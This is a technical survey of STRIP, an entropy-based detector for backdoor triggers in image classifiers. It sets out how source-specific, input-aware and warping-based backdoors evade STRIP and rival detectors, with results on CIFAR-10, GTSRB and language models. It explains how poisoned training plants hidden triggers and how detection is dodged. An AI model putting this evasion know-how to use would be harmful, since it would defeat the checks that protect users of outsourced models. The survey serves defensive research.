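# Backdoor attacks that evade STRIP, the entropy-based detector of Damith Ranasinghe and colleagues

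## How STRIP detects a backdoored input, and what it assumes

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input carries a secret trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular pair of glasses on a face. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen output for inputs with the trigger. STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", detects inputs with the trigger as they reach an image classifier that is already in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), including Damith Ranasinghe of the University of Adelaide, introduced it in *STRIP*, a computer security conference paper.

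NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 demonstration on image classifiers. The attack adds a small patch to some of the training images and relabels those images as a target class chosen by the attacker. A model trained on them learns to assign any image with the patch to the target class. A single pattern that works on every input is called an input-agnostic trigger.

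*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sets out two conditions for an attack like this. The backdoored model must do about as well on clean inputs as a model without a backdoor, or the user will notice. It must also have a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class.

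Users are exposed to backdoors because many of them lack the computing power to train a large network, so they pay someone else to do it. Gao and colleagues assume that this supplier is an attacker who controls the training data, has full knowledge of the model and chooses the trigger's pattern, position and size. The user has only a small set of clean images, the finished model and its output probabilities, and has never seen a triggered image. Testing the model's accuracy on the clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor, and the user can't realistically find a trigger by eye when it could have any shape and sit anywhere. STRIP therefore checks each input as it arrives. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare detectors of this kind to a firewall around a deployed model.

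### The algorithm

STRIP relies on the trigger being so strong that a pattern which overrides everything else in a picture should still do so when the picture is badly damaged. In Gao and colleagues' example, a backdoor makes a model that reads handwritten digits answer 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. When they lay other digits over a clean 8, the model's answers vary widely, but when they lay the same digits over an 8 with the square, it answers 7 every time.

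For an incoming image *x*, STRIP draws *N* images at random from the user's clean set and superimposes each one on a copy of *x*. This step is called blending. The model classifies all *N* blends, and for each blend STRIP computes the Shannon entropy of the output probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. The average of these values is the STRIP entropy of *x*:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n, \qquad H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

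Here *M* is the number of classes and *y*<sub>n,i</sub> is the probability that the model gives to class *i* on the *n*th blend. The entropy of one blend is 0 bits if the model gives one class all the probability. With ten classes, the maximum is about 3.32 bits, reached when the model gives every class the same probability. STRIP flags *x* if *H(x)* is at or below a threshold.

Setting that threshold involves a trade-off between two error rates. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs the detector flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. The user can choose the FRR but cannot measure the FAR without triggered images. Gao and colleagues compute the STRIP entropy of many clean images, treat the values as normally distributed, and place the threshold so that the chosen share of clean images falls below it.

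For example, the STRIP paper tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a backdoor for a large trigger called "trigger c". Clean images had a mean STRIP entropy of 1.11 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1% puts the threshold at 1.11 − 2.33 × 0.31, or about 0.39. The published value is 0.38, and the difference is due to rounding.

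The STRIP formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend taken alone, averaged over the blends. Gao and colleagues describe this quantity as the randomness of the predicted classes, which wrongly suggests that it measures how far the blends disagree with one another. Suppose there are two classes and two blends, and the model's outputs are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The predicted labels are opposite, but each output has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the average is also about 0.08 bits. To measure disagreement, one would average the outputs first, giving (0.5, 0.5), and then take the entropy, which is 1 bit.

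In the original data for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the predicted digit for a clean image changed from blend to blend, but the mean STRIP entropy was only 0.196 bits because the model gave each predicted digit a high probability. The converse case matters more for security. If a model gives the target class a probability of 0.6 on every blend and a rival class 0.4, the label never changes, but STRIP would let the input through because its entropy is 0.97 bits, far above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.38.

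### What the original tests found

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs in each of five set-ups, with 100 blends per input. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean inputs (bits) | Threshold at 1% FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | heart shape, image-sized | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
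| CIFAR-10 | small (trigger b) | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | large (trigger c) | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | small (trigger b) | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

On the photographs and the traffic signs, the entropies of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With trigger c, the lowest clean entropy was 0.092 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.005. The paper's text gives an FAR below 1% in every case at a 1% FRR, but the square trigger on MNIST had an FAR of 1.85%. That rate fell below 1% only at an FRR of 3%. This is partly because the clean images have low entropies, which leave little room for a threshold. At an FRR of 0.05%, the threshold calculated from the normal curve would be below zero and flag nothing. With a deeper network on MNIST, the FAR fell to 0% at a 1% FRR. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the trigger more firmly and react more strongly to perturbations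 of a clean image.

The cost is modest. Ten blends were enough on GTSRB, and they added about 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6.

These 2019 results came from small networks, but they have held up for patch triggers. *NCCR* (2025) used a larger network and reported a detection score for STRIP of 0.988 against a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 and 0.980 on GTSRB. *IDEA* (2026) applied STRIP to AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of inputs with a patch trigger while flagging 1.1% of clean ones, but it caught at most 16.9% of inputs with any other kind of trigger tested.

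The 2019 paper also varied the trigger. A Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 70% transparency gave an FRR and FAR of 0%. A small, almost invisible trigger at 90% transparency gave an FAR of 0.10% at an FRR of 0.5%. Ten triggers for ten different target classes gave a worst-case FAR of 0.1%, and ten triggers for one target class produced no errors. Every trigger was input-agnostic and the attack success rate was above 99.9% in all of these tests, so the results show that the size, faintness and number of triggers matter little to detection as long as the triggers are strong.

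Gao and colleagues also examined triggered images that STRIP had missed. They used a weaker, two-layer network on CIFAR-10, because STRIP missed none with the deeper one. The trigger still worked on four of ten such images, but on the other six it failed to make the model predict the target class, "horse". This suggests that many of STRIP's misses are harmless, but ten images are weak evidence, and the argument covers only triggers that fail on the image itself. A trigger that works on the image and fails only when the image is blended with others would let inputs past STRIP that still fool the model.

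### Text and audio

Late in 2019 Gao, Ranasinghe and six co-authors extended the method to text and audio in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim et al., 2019), calling it STRIP-ViTA (vision, text and audio). The entropy formula stays the same, but the way of disturbing the input changes. For audio, the method adds one recording to another, much as it does with images. For text, which cannot be added this way, it replaces 70% of the words with the most characteristic words from a clean text. The user now sets the threshold without relying on a normal curve, by sorting the entropies of 2,000 clean inputs and, for an FRR of 1%, taking the twentieth lowest.

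STRIP was less accurate on text than on images. On film reviews, which the model sorts into positive and negative, the FAR was 10.3% at an FRR of 3%. With only two classes, replacement words often come from a review of the same class and leave the prediction unchanged. Drawing them from the opposite class cut the FAR to 2.05%. On consumer complaints in ten classes, the FAR was 3.5% for one type of network and 0.15% for another. At the stricter FRR of 1%, the FAR was 7.1% for the film review model and 19.6% and 6.1% for the two complaint models.

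The abstract gives average false acceptance rates (FARs) of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, both at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 3%. In the detailed results, the three text models average 1.9%. The audio figure is for one of two models and excludes triggered recordings that no longer fooled that model. The other model's FAR was 5.45%.

For an image test in the same preprint, Gao and colleagues downloaded a backdoored model that other researchers had released. Its attack success rate was 97.44%, compared with 100% for their own image models. STRIP-ViTA missed 7.3% of triggered images at an FRR of 3%. They attribute these misses to the weaker attack, since the method relies on the attack's strength, and argue that an attacker who deliberately weakens the trigger gives up the main advantage of a backdoor.

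According to the preprint, STRIP-ViTA coped with several advanced attack variants, while each rival detector failed on at least one. The variants were triggers of different sizes, several triggers with separate target classes, and several triggers sharing one target class, all of them input-agnostic. When Gao, Kim and colleagues (2022) published the work in a journal under the same title, they made a narrower claim in the abstract. They write that they evaluated the method against advanced attacks and compared it with recent rivals, but they no longer say that the rivals fail. They also add a condition to the 0% error rates on images, which now hold "given strong attack success rate".

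*SpeechGuard* (2026) adapts STRIP to speech recognition and also sets its threshold from clean samples. *STEP* (2026) tests STRIP on speaker recognition and reports an AUROC of 99.97% for one added-sound trigger and 100% for another. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing scores 50%.

### Three assumptions

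These successes all depend on conditions that an attacker may be able to change, including three that fail for different reasons.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any input, because the trigger must override whatever content blending adds from other classes. A source-specific, or partial, backdoor works only on inputs from classes the attacker has chosen, so blending such an input with one from another class may stop the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues placed these backdoors outside their threat model, but they tested one and concluded that STRIP is not effective against them.

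STRIP also assumes that the trigger survives blending, which Guo and colleagues list as the method's working assumption. A faint pattern spread across the picture may send every image in a dataset to the target class but still stop working when another picture is laid over it. In *NCCR*, STRIP's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.988 for the patch to 0.742 for a trigger mixed into the whole image. *When the World Lies* (2026) found a similar gap in models that predict how a scene will change so that a controller can plan its actions, with an AUROC of 1.00 for a patch and 0.72 for an additive pattern. An attacker can also make a trigger fragile on purpose. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tested the argument about weak attacks and found that the entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped heavily once the attack success rate was low.

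In language models, whether a trigger survives STRIP's mixing can depend on the length of the text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used a backdoor that fires when an input passes a certain length, and tested a version of STRIP that mixes in clean text and measures the entropy of the first word or word fragment the model produces. This version detected the backdoor only when the added text made the input well over that length, and short inputs gave almost no signal.

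Finally, STRIP assumes that the attacker has not trained the model to alter the entropy that STRIP measures. Even if a trigger works on every input and the target class still ranks first in every blend, the attacker can train the model to give less confident predictions on blended inputs. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Gao and colleagues tried one, which they call entropy manipulation, and argued that a user could spot it because clean images would have odd entropies. But the user has to measure those entropies on the attacker's model, so the same training that changes the entropy of a triggered input can also move the detection threshold.

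## Triggers that work only on chosen classes

A source-specific backdoor responds to the trigger only on inputs from classes the attacker has chosen, called source classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, give the example of a face recognition system that misidentifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive when the administrator wears the trigger. If anyone else wears it, the system still recognises them correctly.

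To get this effect, the attacker trains the model on triggered images from the source class, labeled as the target class, and triggered images from other classes, labeled correctly. The model can't rely on the trigger alone, so it learns the trigger in combination with features of the source class.

STRIP depends on a trigger being strong enough to work regardless of the rest of the image, as ordinary triggers are. Tang and colleagues trained models on GTSRB, the traffic sign dataset, with mislabelled triggered images from a single class and no correctly labelled triggered images. The models still classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target class. When Tang and colleagues pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the figure was 98.7%.

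### Why blending weakens the trigger

When STRIP overlays a second face on the administrator's, the trigger remains, but the administrator's features are mixed with someone else's. The model was trained to ignore the trigger on other people, so its prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for a clean input. The trigger stays mostly effective only if the second image also comes from a source class. A second image from the target class also makes the attacker's label more likely, because it shows the target.

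In a rough calculation for CIFAR-10, STRIP detects a trigger that works on seven source classes but misses one that works on a single class. Suppose that the user's clean images are spread evenly over the ten classes. Suppose also that a blend has zero entropy if the second image comes from a source class or the target class, and otherwise has 0.97 bits, the mean for clean images in the STRIP paper's test of a small trigger. With seven source classes, eight blends in ten have zero entropy, so the STRIP entropy is 0.2 × 0.97, or about 0.19 bits. That is below the test's threshold of 0.28, and STRIP flags the input. With one source class, only two blends in ten have zero entropy, so the STRIP entropy is about 0.78 bits, well above the threshold, and the input passes.

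### The STRIP authors' test and response

Gao and colleagues tested a source-specific backdoor on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes, which by this reasoning is an easy case for STRIP. The target class was "horse" and the source classes were the other animals, aeroplanes and cars. The trigger succeeded on 98.20% of images from the source classes, compared with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, the two remaining classes. The model classified 85.56% of clean images correctly, against 88.27% for a model without a backdoor.

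Gao and colleagues then plotted the STRIP entropies of 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two distributions looked different, and they suggest that inputs with extremely low entropy are the most likely to carry the trigger. They give no false acceptance rate (FAR) for this test. A user would need some triggered images to look for a useful threshold this way, and the user in their threat model has no such images.

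Gao and colleagues mainly reply that source-specific backdoors lie outside their threat model. They state this limit openly, and it is fair for a first paper on a method. But the attacker in their threat model already controls the training data, and their own test shows that such an attacker can build a source-specific backdoor with little loss of accuracy. The exclusion is therefore an assumption about what the attacker wants, which a user can't control. Gao and colleagues regard a trigger that works on every input as the main strength of a backdoor, but someone who wants cars to misread stop signs doesn't need the trigger to work on other signs.

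Gao and colleagues also argue that an attacker who wants input-specific effects might prefer adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to fool an untampered model. These are easier to use because the attacker needs no access to the training data or the model. The argument works for someone who wants to alter one digital picture, but with a source-specific trigger, the same sticker or pair of glasses works on every image of the source class. Gao and colleagues also point out in the STRIP paper that a camera may fail to pick up the tiny changes in an adversarial example, whereas a physical trigger survives changes of distance and lighting.

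Source-specific backdoors are harder to build in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, because an attacker can't add correctly labelled triggered images to classes that other participants own. The supplier in STRIP's threat model doesn't face this obstacle, since it holds all the data.

Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against triggers that work only on chosen classes, and they leave the problem to future work. They add that Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, two other detectors of the time, have the same weakness.

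### How badly STRIP does

Tang and colleagues measured STRIP's failure using its original code. Their attacker is weaker than the one in the STRIP paper, since it can add training data but not control the training. On GTSRB, with one source class, the trigger succeeded on 98.0% of source-class images and 4.7% of others. They set STRIP's threshold to catch a fixed share of triggered inputs. The table gives the resulting false rejection rates (FRRs), the shares of clean inputs that STRIP flagged by mistake.

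| Dataset | Triggered inputs caught | FRR, input-agnostic trigger | FRR, source-specific trigger | FRR, source-specific, blending only with source-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 95% | 1.82% | 75.4% | 54.2% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 4.66% | 95.7% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0% | 71.8% | 39.4% |

This design gives STRIP the triggered samples that Gao and colleagues said it lacked, but they barely help on GTSRB. To catch 95% of triggered inputs, the user would have to reject three-quarters of clean ones. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlap, so no threshold can separate them.

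STRIP did better on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, because a random image is more likely to come from the source class when there are ten classes than 43. The last column shows a test of that explanation, in which STRIP was given the source class and blended inputs only with images from it. Errors fell but remained high, so images from other classes are not the only problem. Tang and colleagues think that superimposing any two images destroys some of the features the model uses to recognise the source class.

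### Detectors that read the model's hidden layers

Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, leaves the input alone and examines its latent representation, the activations of a hidden layer for that input. SCAn treats each representation *r* of an image in class *t* as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

Here *μ*<sub>t</sub> is what members of the class have in common, such as one person's facial features, and *ε* is variation such as pose or expression. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class, so it can learn the pattern from a small clean dataset. A normal class then forms one group around a single *μ*<sub>t</sub>. The target class of a backdoored model contains two groups, because triggered images of the administrator sit alongside genuine images of the chief executive. SCAn compares how well the two descriptions fit the set of representations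 *R*<sub>t</sub>:

$$J_t = 2\log\frac{P(R_t \mid \text{two groups})}{P(R_t \mid \text{one group})}$$

SCAn marks class *t* as the target if the value for *t* is unusually high compared with the values for the other classes. At run time, it flags an input if the predicted class is marked as a target and the input falls in the group with fewer clean images.

At the same 95% detection rate against the same source-specific attack, SCAn had an FRR of 0.32% on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. But it works reliably only after receiving about 50 triggered images, because a second group has to form. That may be acceptable for a busy online service, but an attacker trying to get through a locked door needs to succeed only once. SCAn also needs access to the model's hidden layers, whereas STRIP needs only the output probabilities.

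Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, designed an attack to defeat SCAn as well. It combines a source-specific backdoor with triggers made for individual images, so a trigger taken from one image does not work on another. The attack succeeded at least 98.4% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of clean images, then tested the detector on 2,000 triggered images from the source class and 2,000 harmless images. Half of the harmless images carried a trigger but came from other classes, so they did not activate the backdoor.

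| Detector | Triggered inputs caught, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SCAn | 44% | 36.5% | 99.5% |
| TED | 100% | 100% | 100% |

STRIP's FAR was therefore at least 99.5%. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would have caught more triggered images, so in this test a triggered image was less likely than a clean one to have very low entropy. But the attack changes two things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the source-specific part. The test by Tang and colleagues isolates that part better because their trigger is the same on every image.

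Mo and colleagues also report that STRIP fails when it blends inputs only with source-class images, and they attribute this to triggers that cannot be reused. The plot they cite is labelled as comparing clean images with triggered images from other classes, which would not test the claim.

Their own detector, TED, sorts a set of clean images at each layer of the network by their distance from the input, and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. If the model classifies a triggered 5 as a 4, the input still resembles other 5s in the early layers, so the nearest 4 ranks low and reaches the top only near the last layer. For a genuine 4, another 4 should rank high at every layer. TED learns the normal pattern of ranks from clean images and flags inputs that depart from it, so the user does not need any triggered samples.

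TED detected 100% of triggered images but also flagged between 4.59% and 5.5% of images without a trigger. It did about as well as SCAn against the plain source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues. When it caught 95% of triggered inputs, its false rejection rate was 0.75% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB, and it worked without first receiving 50 triggered images. Like SCAn, it needs access to the model's internals.

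### What the STRIP authors did next

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) tries to remove the trigger from an image before the model classifies it, without blending images as STRIP does. It finds the region that contributes most to the prediction, cuts it out and uses a second network to fill in a plausible replacement. The model then classifies the repaired image. This suits self-driving cars, which must still read a road sign when the input may contain a trigger.

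Doan and colleagues tested Februus on a source-specific backdoor in a face recognition model with 170 people, 50 of whom were source classes. Februus cut the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. After repair, the model's accuracy was 83.61% on images that had carried the trigger and 89.60% on clean images. Doan and colleagues say they could have reduced the attack's success further by giving up some accuracy.

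Removing the trigger has an advantage over STRIP here, because it works whether or not the trigger depends on the source class. Still, about one attempt in seven succeeded against Februus, compared with at most 0.32% in Doan and colleagues' tests of three other advanced attacks. Februus is also designed for triggers that occupy a distinct region of the picture. In the same paper, Doan and colleagues write that STRIP "lacks the capability" to handle source-specific backdoors. This agrees with the earlier concession, and Ranasinghe is an author of both papers.

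Derui Wang, another STRIP author, helped develop Beatrix, a detector aimed at triggers that change from input to input (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *The “Beatrix” Resurrections*). It uses correlations between features in the latent representation. In tests by Mo and colleagues, Beatrix caught between 82.5% and 100% of triggered inputs from the source class. On GTSRB, it also flagged 62.55% of triggered images from other classes. Mo and colleagues count these as false alarms because the model classified them correctly, but a user might welcome some of them, since any triggered image is a sign that the model has a backdoor.

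Gao later helped develop a source-specific attack designed to evade defences against such attacks, presented in *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022). Gao and Wang, the first author, contributed equally, and Ranasinghe was not involved. The paper does not retest STRIP, relying instead on Tang and colleagues' finding that existing source-specific attacks easily bypass it.

The paper also gives a reason, absent from the STRIP paper, for using a source-specific trigger. If an input-agnostic trigger is a pair of glasses, ordinary users with similar glasses may set it off by accident and expose the backdoor. This is less likely with a source-specific trigger.

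CASSOCK makes the trigger resemble normal features of the target class, so it stands out less in both the image and the hidden layers. CASSOCK also makes the trigger more selective. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version succeeded on 96.33% of triggered images from the source class and 1.7% of those from other classes. An ordinary source-specific attack succeeded on 92.84% and 13.7%, respectively.

Februus repaired 60.8% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and 57.2% on GTSRB under the ordinary attack, but only 5.7% and 4.2% under the strongest version of CASSOCK. Wang and colleagues used SCAn to check whole training sets for poisoned images. It detected 64% and 61% of the sets under the ordinary attack and none under CASSOCK. The results for the ordinary attack are well below those Tang and colleagues reported for SCAn, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the details of the attack and the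 model.

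## Triggers that fail when the image is blended

An attacker can make blending disrupt a trigger by restricting the trigger to chosen classes. Two attacks from VinAI Research, a Vietnamese laboratory, instead use triggers that work on images from any class but stop working when STRIP blends in another image. The first attack uses a different trigger for each image, while the second uses the same trigger for all of them. In both, the attacker controls the training, as in STRIP's threat model.

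### A separate trigger for each image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) use a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. They also train the classifier to label an image correctly when it carries a trigger made for another image. Mo and colleagues combined triggers of this kind with a source-specific backdoor in their attack on SCAn, while Nguyen and Tran use input-specific triggers alone.

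On CIFAR-10, the model classified 94.65% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.32% of triggered images to the target class. When each image carried another image's trigger, the model still classified 88.16% correctly. The swapped triggers therefore caused errors on at most 11.84% of images, and the model misclassified about 5% even without a trigger.

Triggers that merely look different from one another don't have this effect. When Nguyen and Tran trained without borrowed triggers, accuracy on images with borrowed triggers fell to about 10%, as expected if nearly every trigger sends nearly every image to the same one of ten classes. Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for a small pattern that works on all images, then found the backdoor easily.

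Nguyen and Tran argue that STRIP fails because blending changes the picture, so it no longer matches its trigger and the backdoor stays inactive. The test with borrowed triggers only partly supports this, because it removes the matching picture entirely, whereas STRIP keeps a fainter version of it and adds a second picture. How closely the blended picture still matches the trigger could vary between models.

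### One warp for every image

The trigger in Nguyen and Tran (2021), *WaNet*, is a slight warp of the whole image, as if the picture were on a rubber sheet, with nothing added to it. The attacker uses the same warp every time. People find it hard to see. Forty volunteers who had learned how the attack works judged a mixture of original and warped traffic signs, and they took 38.6% of the warped ones for originals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

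On CIFAR-10, the model classified 94.15% of clean images correctly, and the attack success rate was 99.55%. The warp is therefore a strong input-agnostic trigger. When Nguyen and Tran used a phone to photograph 50 warped images on a screen, the attack still succeeded on 96% of them. By the STRIP paper's reasoning, such a trigger should be easy to detect.

Nguyen and Tran argue that WaNet evades STRIP because blending the input with another image breaks the warp. A patch trigger consists of added pixels, which stay in place but become fainter when a second image is blended in. WaNet instead shifts the edges and textures already in the image, and the second image adds edges that haven't been shifted.

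The backdoor also requires a warp close to the attacker's. Nguyen and Tran trained the model to ignore warps made by adding random noise to the attacker's warp, and it correctly classified 93.55% of images with these altered warps. They introduced this training to defeat Neural Cleanse and did not measure how much it contributes to evading STRIP.

WaNet shows that even an input-agnostic trigger can evade STRIP, and that a trigger can still work after the image is photographed but fail when it is blended with another image. The original STRIP tests could not reveal this difference because every image trigger in them was a pattern placed on or over the picture.

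### What the entropy plots establish

In both attack papers, Nguyen and Tran present their STRIP results as entropy plots and base their claim of evasion on the similar entropy ranges. Neither paper gives a false acceptance rate (FAR) at a stated false rejection rate (FRR).

If the entropy ranges of clean and triggered images overlap, no threshold can separate them perfectly, as one did for Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10. But the overlap doesn't show how many triggered images get through. Suppose that clean and triggered entropies both run from 0.1 to 2 bits, but 1% of clean images and 90% of triggered images fall below 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 would then catch 90% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%.

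The argument has a second gap because both papers compare the backdoored model's entropies with those of a clean model, while a STRIP user has only the suspect model.

### Smoothing instead of blending

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether simple image processing would disable the input-aware trigger. They either smoothed the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs fine detail, or reduced the number of colours. They tested one model with a single target class and another that classifies each triggered image as the class after its true one.

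| Processing | One target: clean accuracy | One target: attack success | Varying targets: clean accuracy | Varying targets: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% | 94.49% | 93.16% |
| Mild smoothing | 69.30% | 99.61% | 68.37% | 66.63% |
| Strong smoothing | 35.24% | 99.67% | 34.76% | 35.29% |
| Colour depth of 3 bits | 85.81% | 98.76% | 86.56% | 85.38% |
| Colour depth of 1 bit | 22.87% | 89.94% | 28.22% | 25.18% |

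Nguyen and Tran present the one-target results as a strength of the attack, since the trigger survives the processing. For a defender, the results look more like a way to detect it. STRIP is designed to detect triggers that keep working while the rest of the picture becomes unrecognisable, and here smoothing reveals the contrast between triggered and clean images that blending misses.

A detector could flag every input whose predicted class stays the same after strong smoothing. It would catch nearly all triggered images, because at least 98.9% of them go to the target class both before and after smoothing. It would also wrongly flag between 30% and 41% of clean images, which is far too many for practical use, although the test does partly distinguish triggered images from clean ones. These are rough estimates inferred from the published accuracies, because Nguyen and Tran did not build such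 a detector.

With varying targets, the gap between clean accuracy and attack success vanishes, but the trigger may still work after smoothing. To send a horse to the class after "horse", the model must first recognise the horse. If smoothing hides the horse, the trigger may still act but send the image to the wrong class. The nearly equal rates, 34.76% and 35.29%, are consistent with a trigger that works whenever the model recognises the picture. However, predictions for triggered images would change as readily as those for clean images, so this detection idea works only against a backdoor with a single target.

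*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* introduces TeCo, a detector that tests a broader version of the idea. TeCo applies fifteen kinds of corruption to the input, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, and makes each one gradually more severe until the predicted class changes. The severity needed tends to be similar across corruptions for a clean image, but it varies widely for a triggered one, so TeCo flags inputs with wide variation.

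On CIFAR-10, TeCo missed 6% of input-aware triggers and 9% of WaNet triggers while flagging 10% of clean images. With a different network, it missed 21% of input-aware triggers and flagged 22% of clean images. These figures use the best threshold for each attack, which a user without triggered images could not find. Averaged over all the attacks and datasets, TeCo's AUROC was 0.661 with only the blurring corruptions and 0.945 with all fifteen corruptions. When the target varied by class, its average AUROC on GTSRB was 0.77, compared with 0.39 for STRIP.

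### Retests of STRIP

Three groups have measured how well STRIP detects the input-aware attack, and two also tested it against WaNet. Their results agree for WaNet on small images but differ sharply for the input-aware attack.

Ma and colleagues, who developed Beatrix, used the attackers' own code and confirmed that borrowed triggers rarely worked. They tested STRIP on 4,000 inputs from each dataset, half of them triggered. STRIP caught 20.9% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on GTSRB, compared with 87.8% and 86.7% for ordinary fixed triggers. They report precision, the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger, instead of an FRR. Their precision figures imply that STRIP flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones, at about 27% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on GTSRB.

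STRIP did no better in the TeCo paper. For both attacks, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and with two networks, the best threshold flagged every image, so no threshold usefully separated clean images from triggered ones. The TeCo paper reverses the STRIP paper's labels for the two error rates, so a FAR of 1.00 there means that STRIP flagged every clean image.

That test may exaggerate STRIP's weakness, though. Even against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the best threshold flagged 37% of clean images and missed 15% of triggered ones, far worse than its near-perfect results elsewhere. The patch attack was also weaker than those in the original STRIP tests, with a success rate of 95%.

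Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated each experiment ten times and report the average AUROC in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| Test of STRIP | Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware, GTSRB | WaNet, CIFAR-10 | WaNet, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: triggered inputs caught | 20.9% | 23.0% | – | – |
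| TeCo paper: clean inputs flagged at best threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Xian and colleagues: AUROC | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

STRIP's AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, worse than guessing, because triggered images tended to have higher entropies than clean ones. It did somewhat better on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of larger images in 200 classes. In the TeCo paper's tests there, STRIP missed 41% to 45% of WaNet triggers while flagging about 31% of clean images. *NCCR* (2025) and *IDEA* (2026) report similar drops in STRIP's performance for triggers other than patches.

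The input-aware results are harder to reconcile. On GTSRB, Xian and colleagues found almost perfect detection, while Ma and colleagues found that STRIP did worse than chance. The attack code may explain the difference. Xian and colleagues ran the attacks from public software packages with default settings. They report that the backdoors worked, but their main results don't include whether triggers borrowed from other images failed. If the packaged version produced triggers that work on many images, STRIP would have an ordinary input-agnostic trigger to detect. When Nguyen and Tran left out the training on borrowed triggers, their attack began producing such triggers but kept its high success rate.

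The network may matter too. In the TeCo paper's tests on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, STRIP separated input-aware triggers from clean images well with one network but failed with another. Repeat runs gave AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.40, but the network that did better in one set of results did worse in the other, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Even at its better scores, STRIP can miss triggered images. If clean and triggered entropies both follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.84 means that STRIP catches only about 18% of triggered images at an FRR of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.99 means that it catches about 83%. The evidence that WaNet evades STRIP on small images is therefore strong, while the input-aware attack evades it in some implementations and perhaps not in others.

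### Detectors that need no blending

Beatrix leaves the image intact and examines how the channels of a hidden layer respond together. Each channel detects some feature and records where in the image it occurs. If *v* is the matrix of these responses, with one row per channel, Beatrix computes

$$G^p = \left(v^p (v^p)^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

for several values of *p*, taking the powers entry by entry. An entry of *G* is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places, and higher values of *p* give more weight to the strongest responses. From about 30 clean images per class, Beatrix learns a normal range for each entry. It flags an input if its entries lie too far outside the ranges for the predicted class.

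Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix caught 99.0% of input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on GTSRB. Their precision figures imply FRRs of about 5% and 0.2%. In the same CIFAR-10 test, SCAn, which compares average representations, caught only 28.6%. Triggered images can have nearly the same average representation as the target class and still differ in how their features occur together.

Xian and colleagues also use the latent representation, *r*, but measure its distance from the average clean representation *μ*:

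$$s(r) = (r-\mu)^{\top} M^{-1} (r-\mu)$$

The matrix *M* describes how clean representations vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where clean images hardly differ. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for the input-aware attack on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For WaNet it was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on GTSRB.

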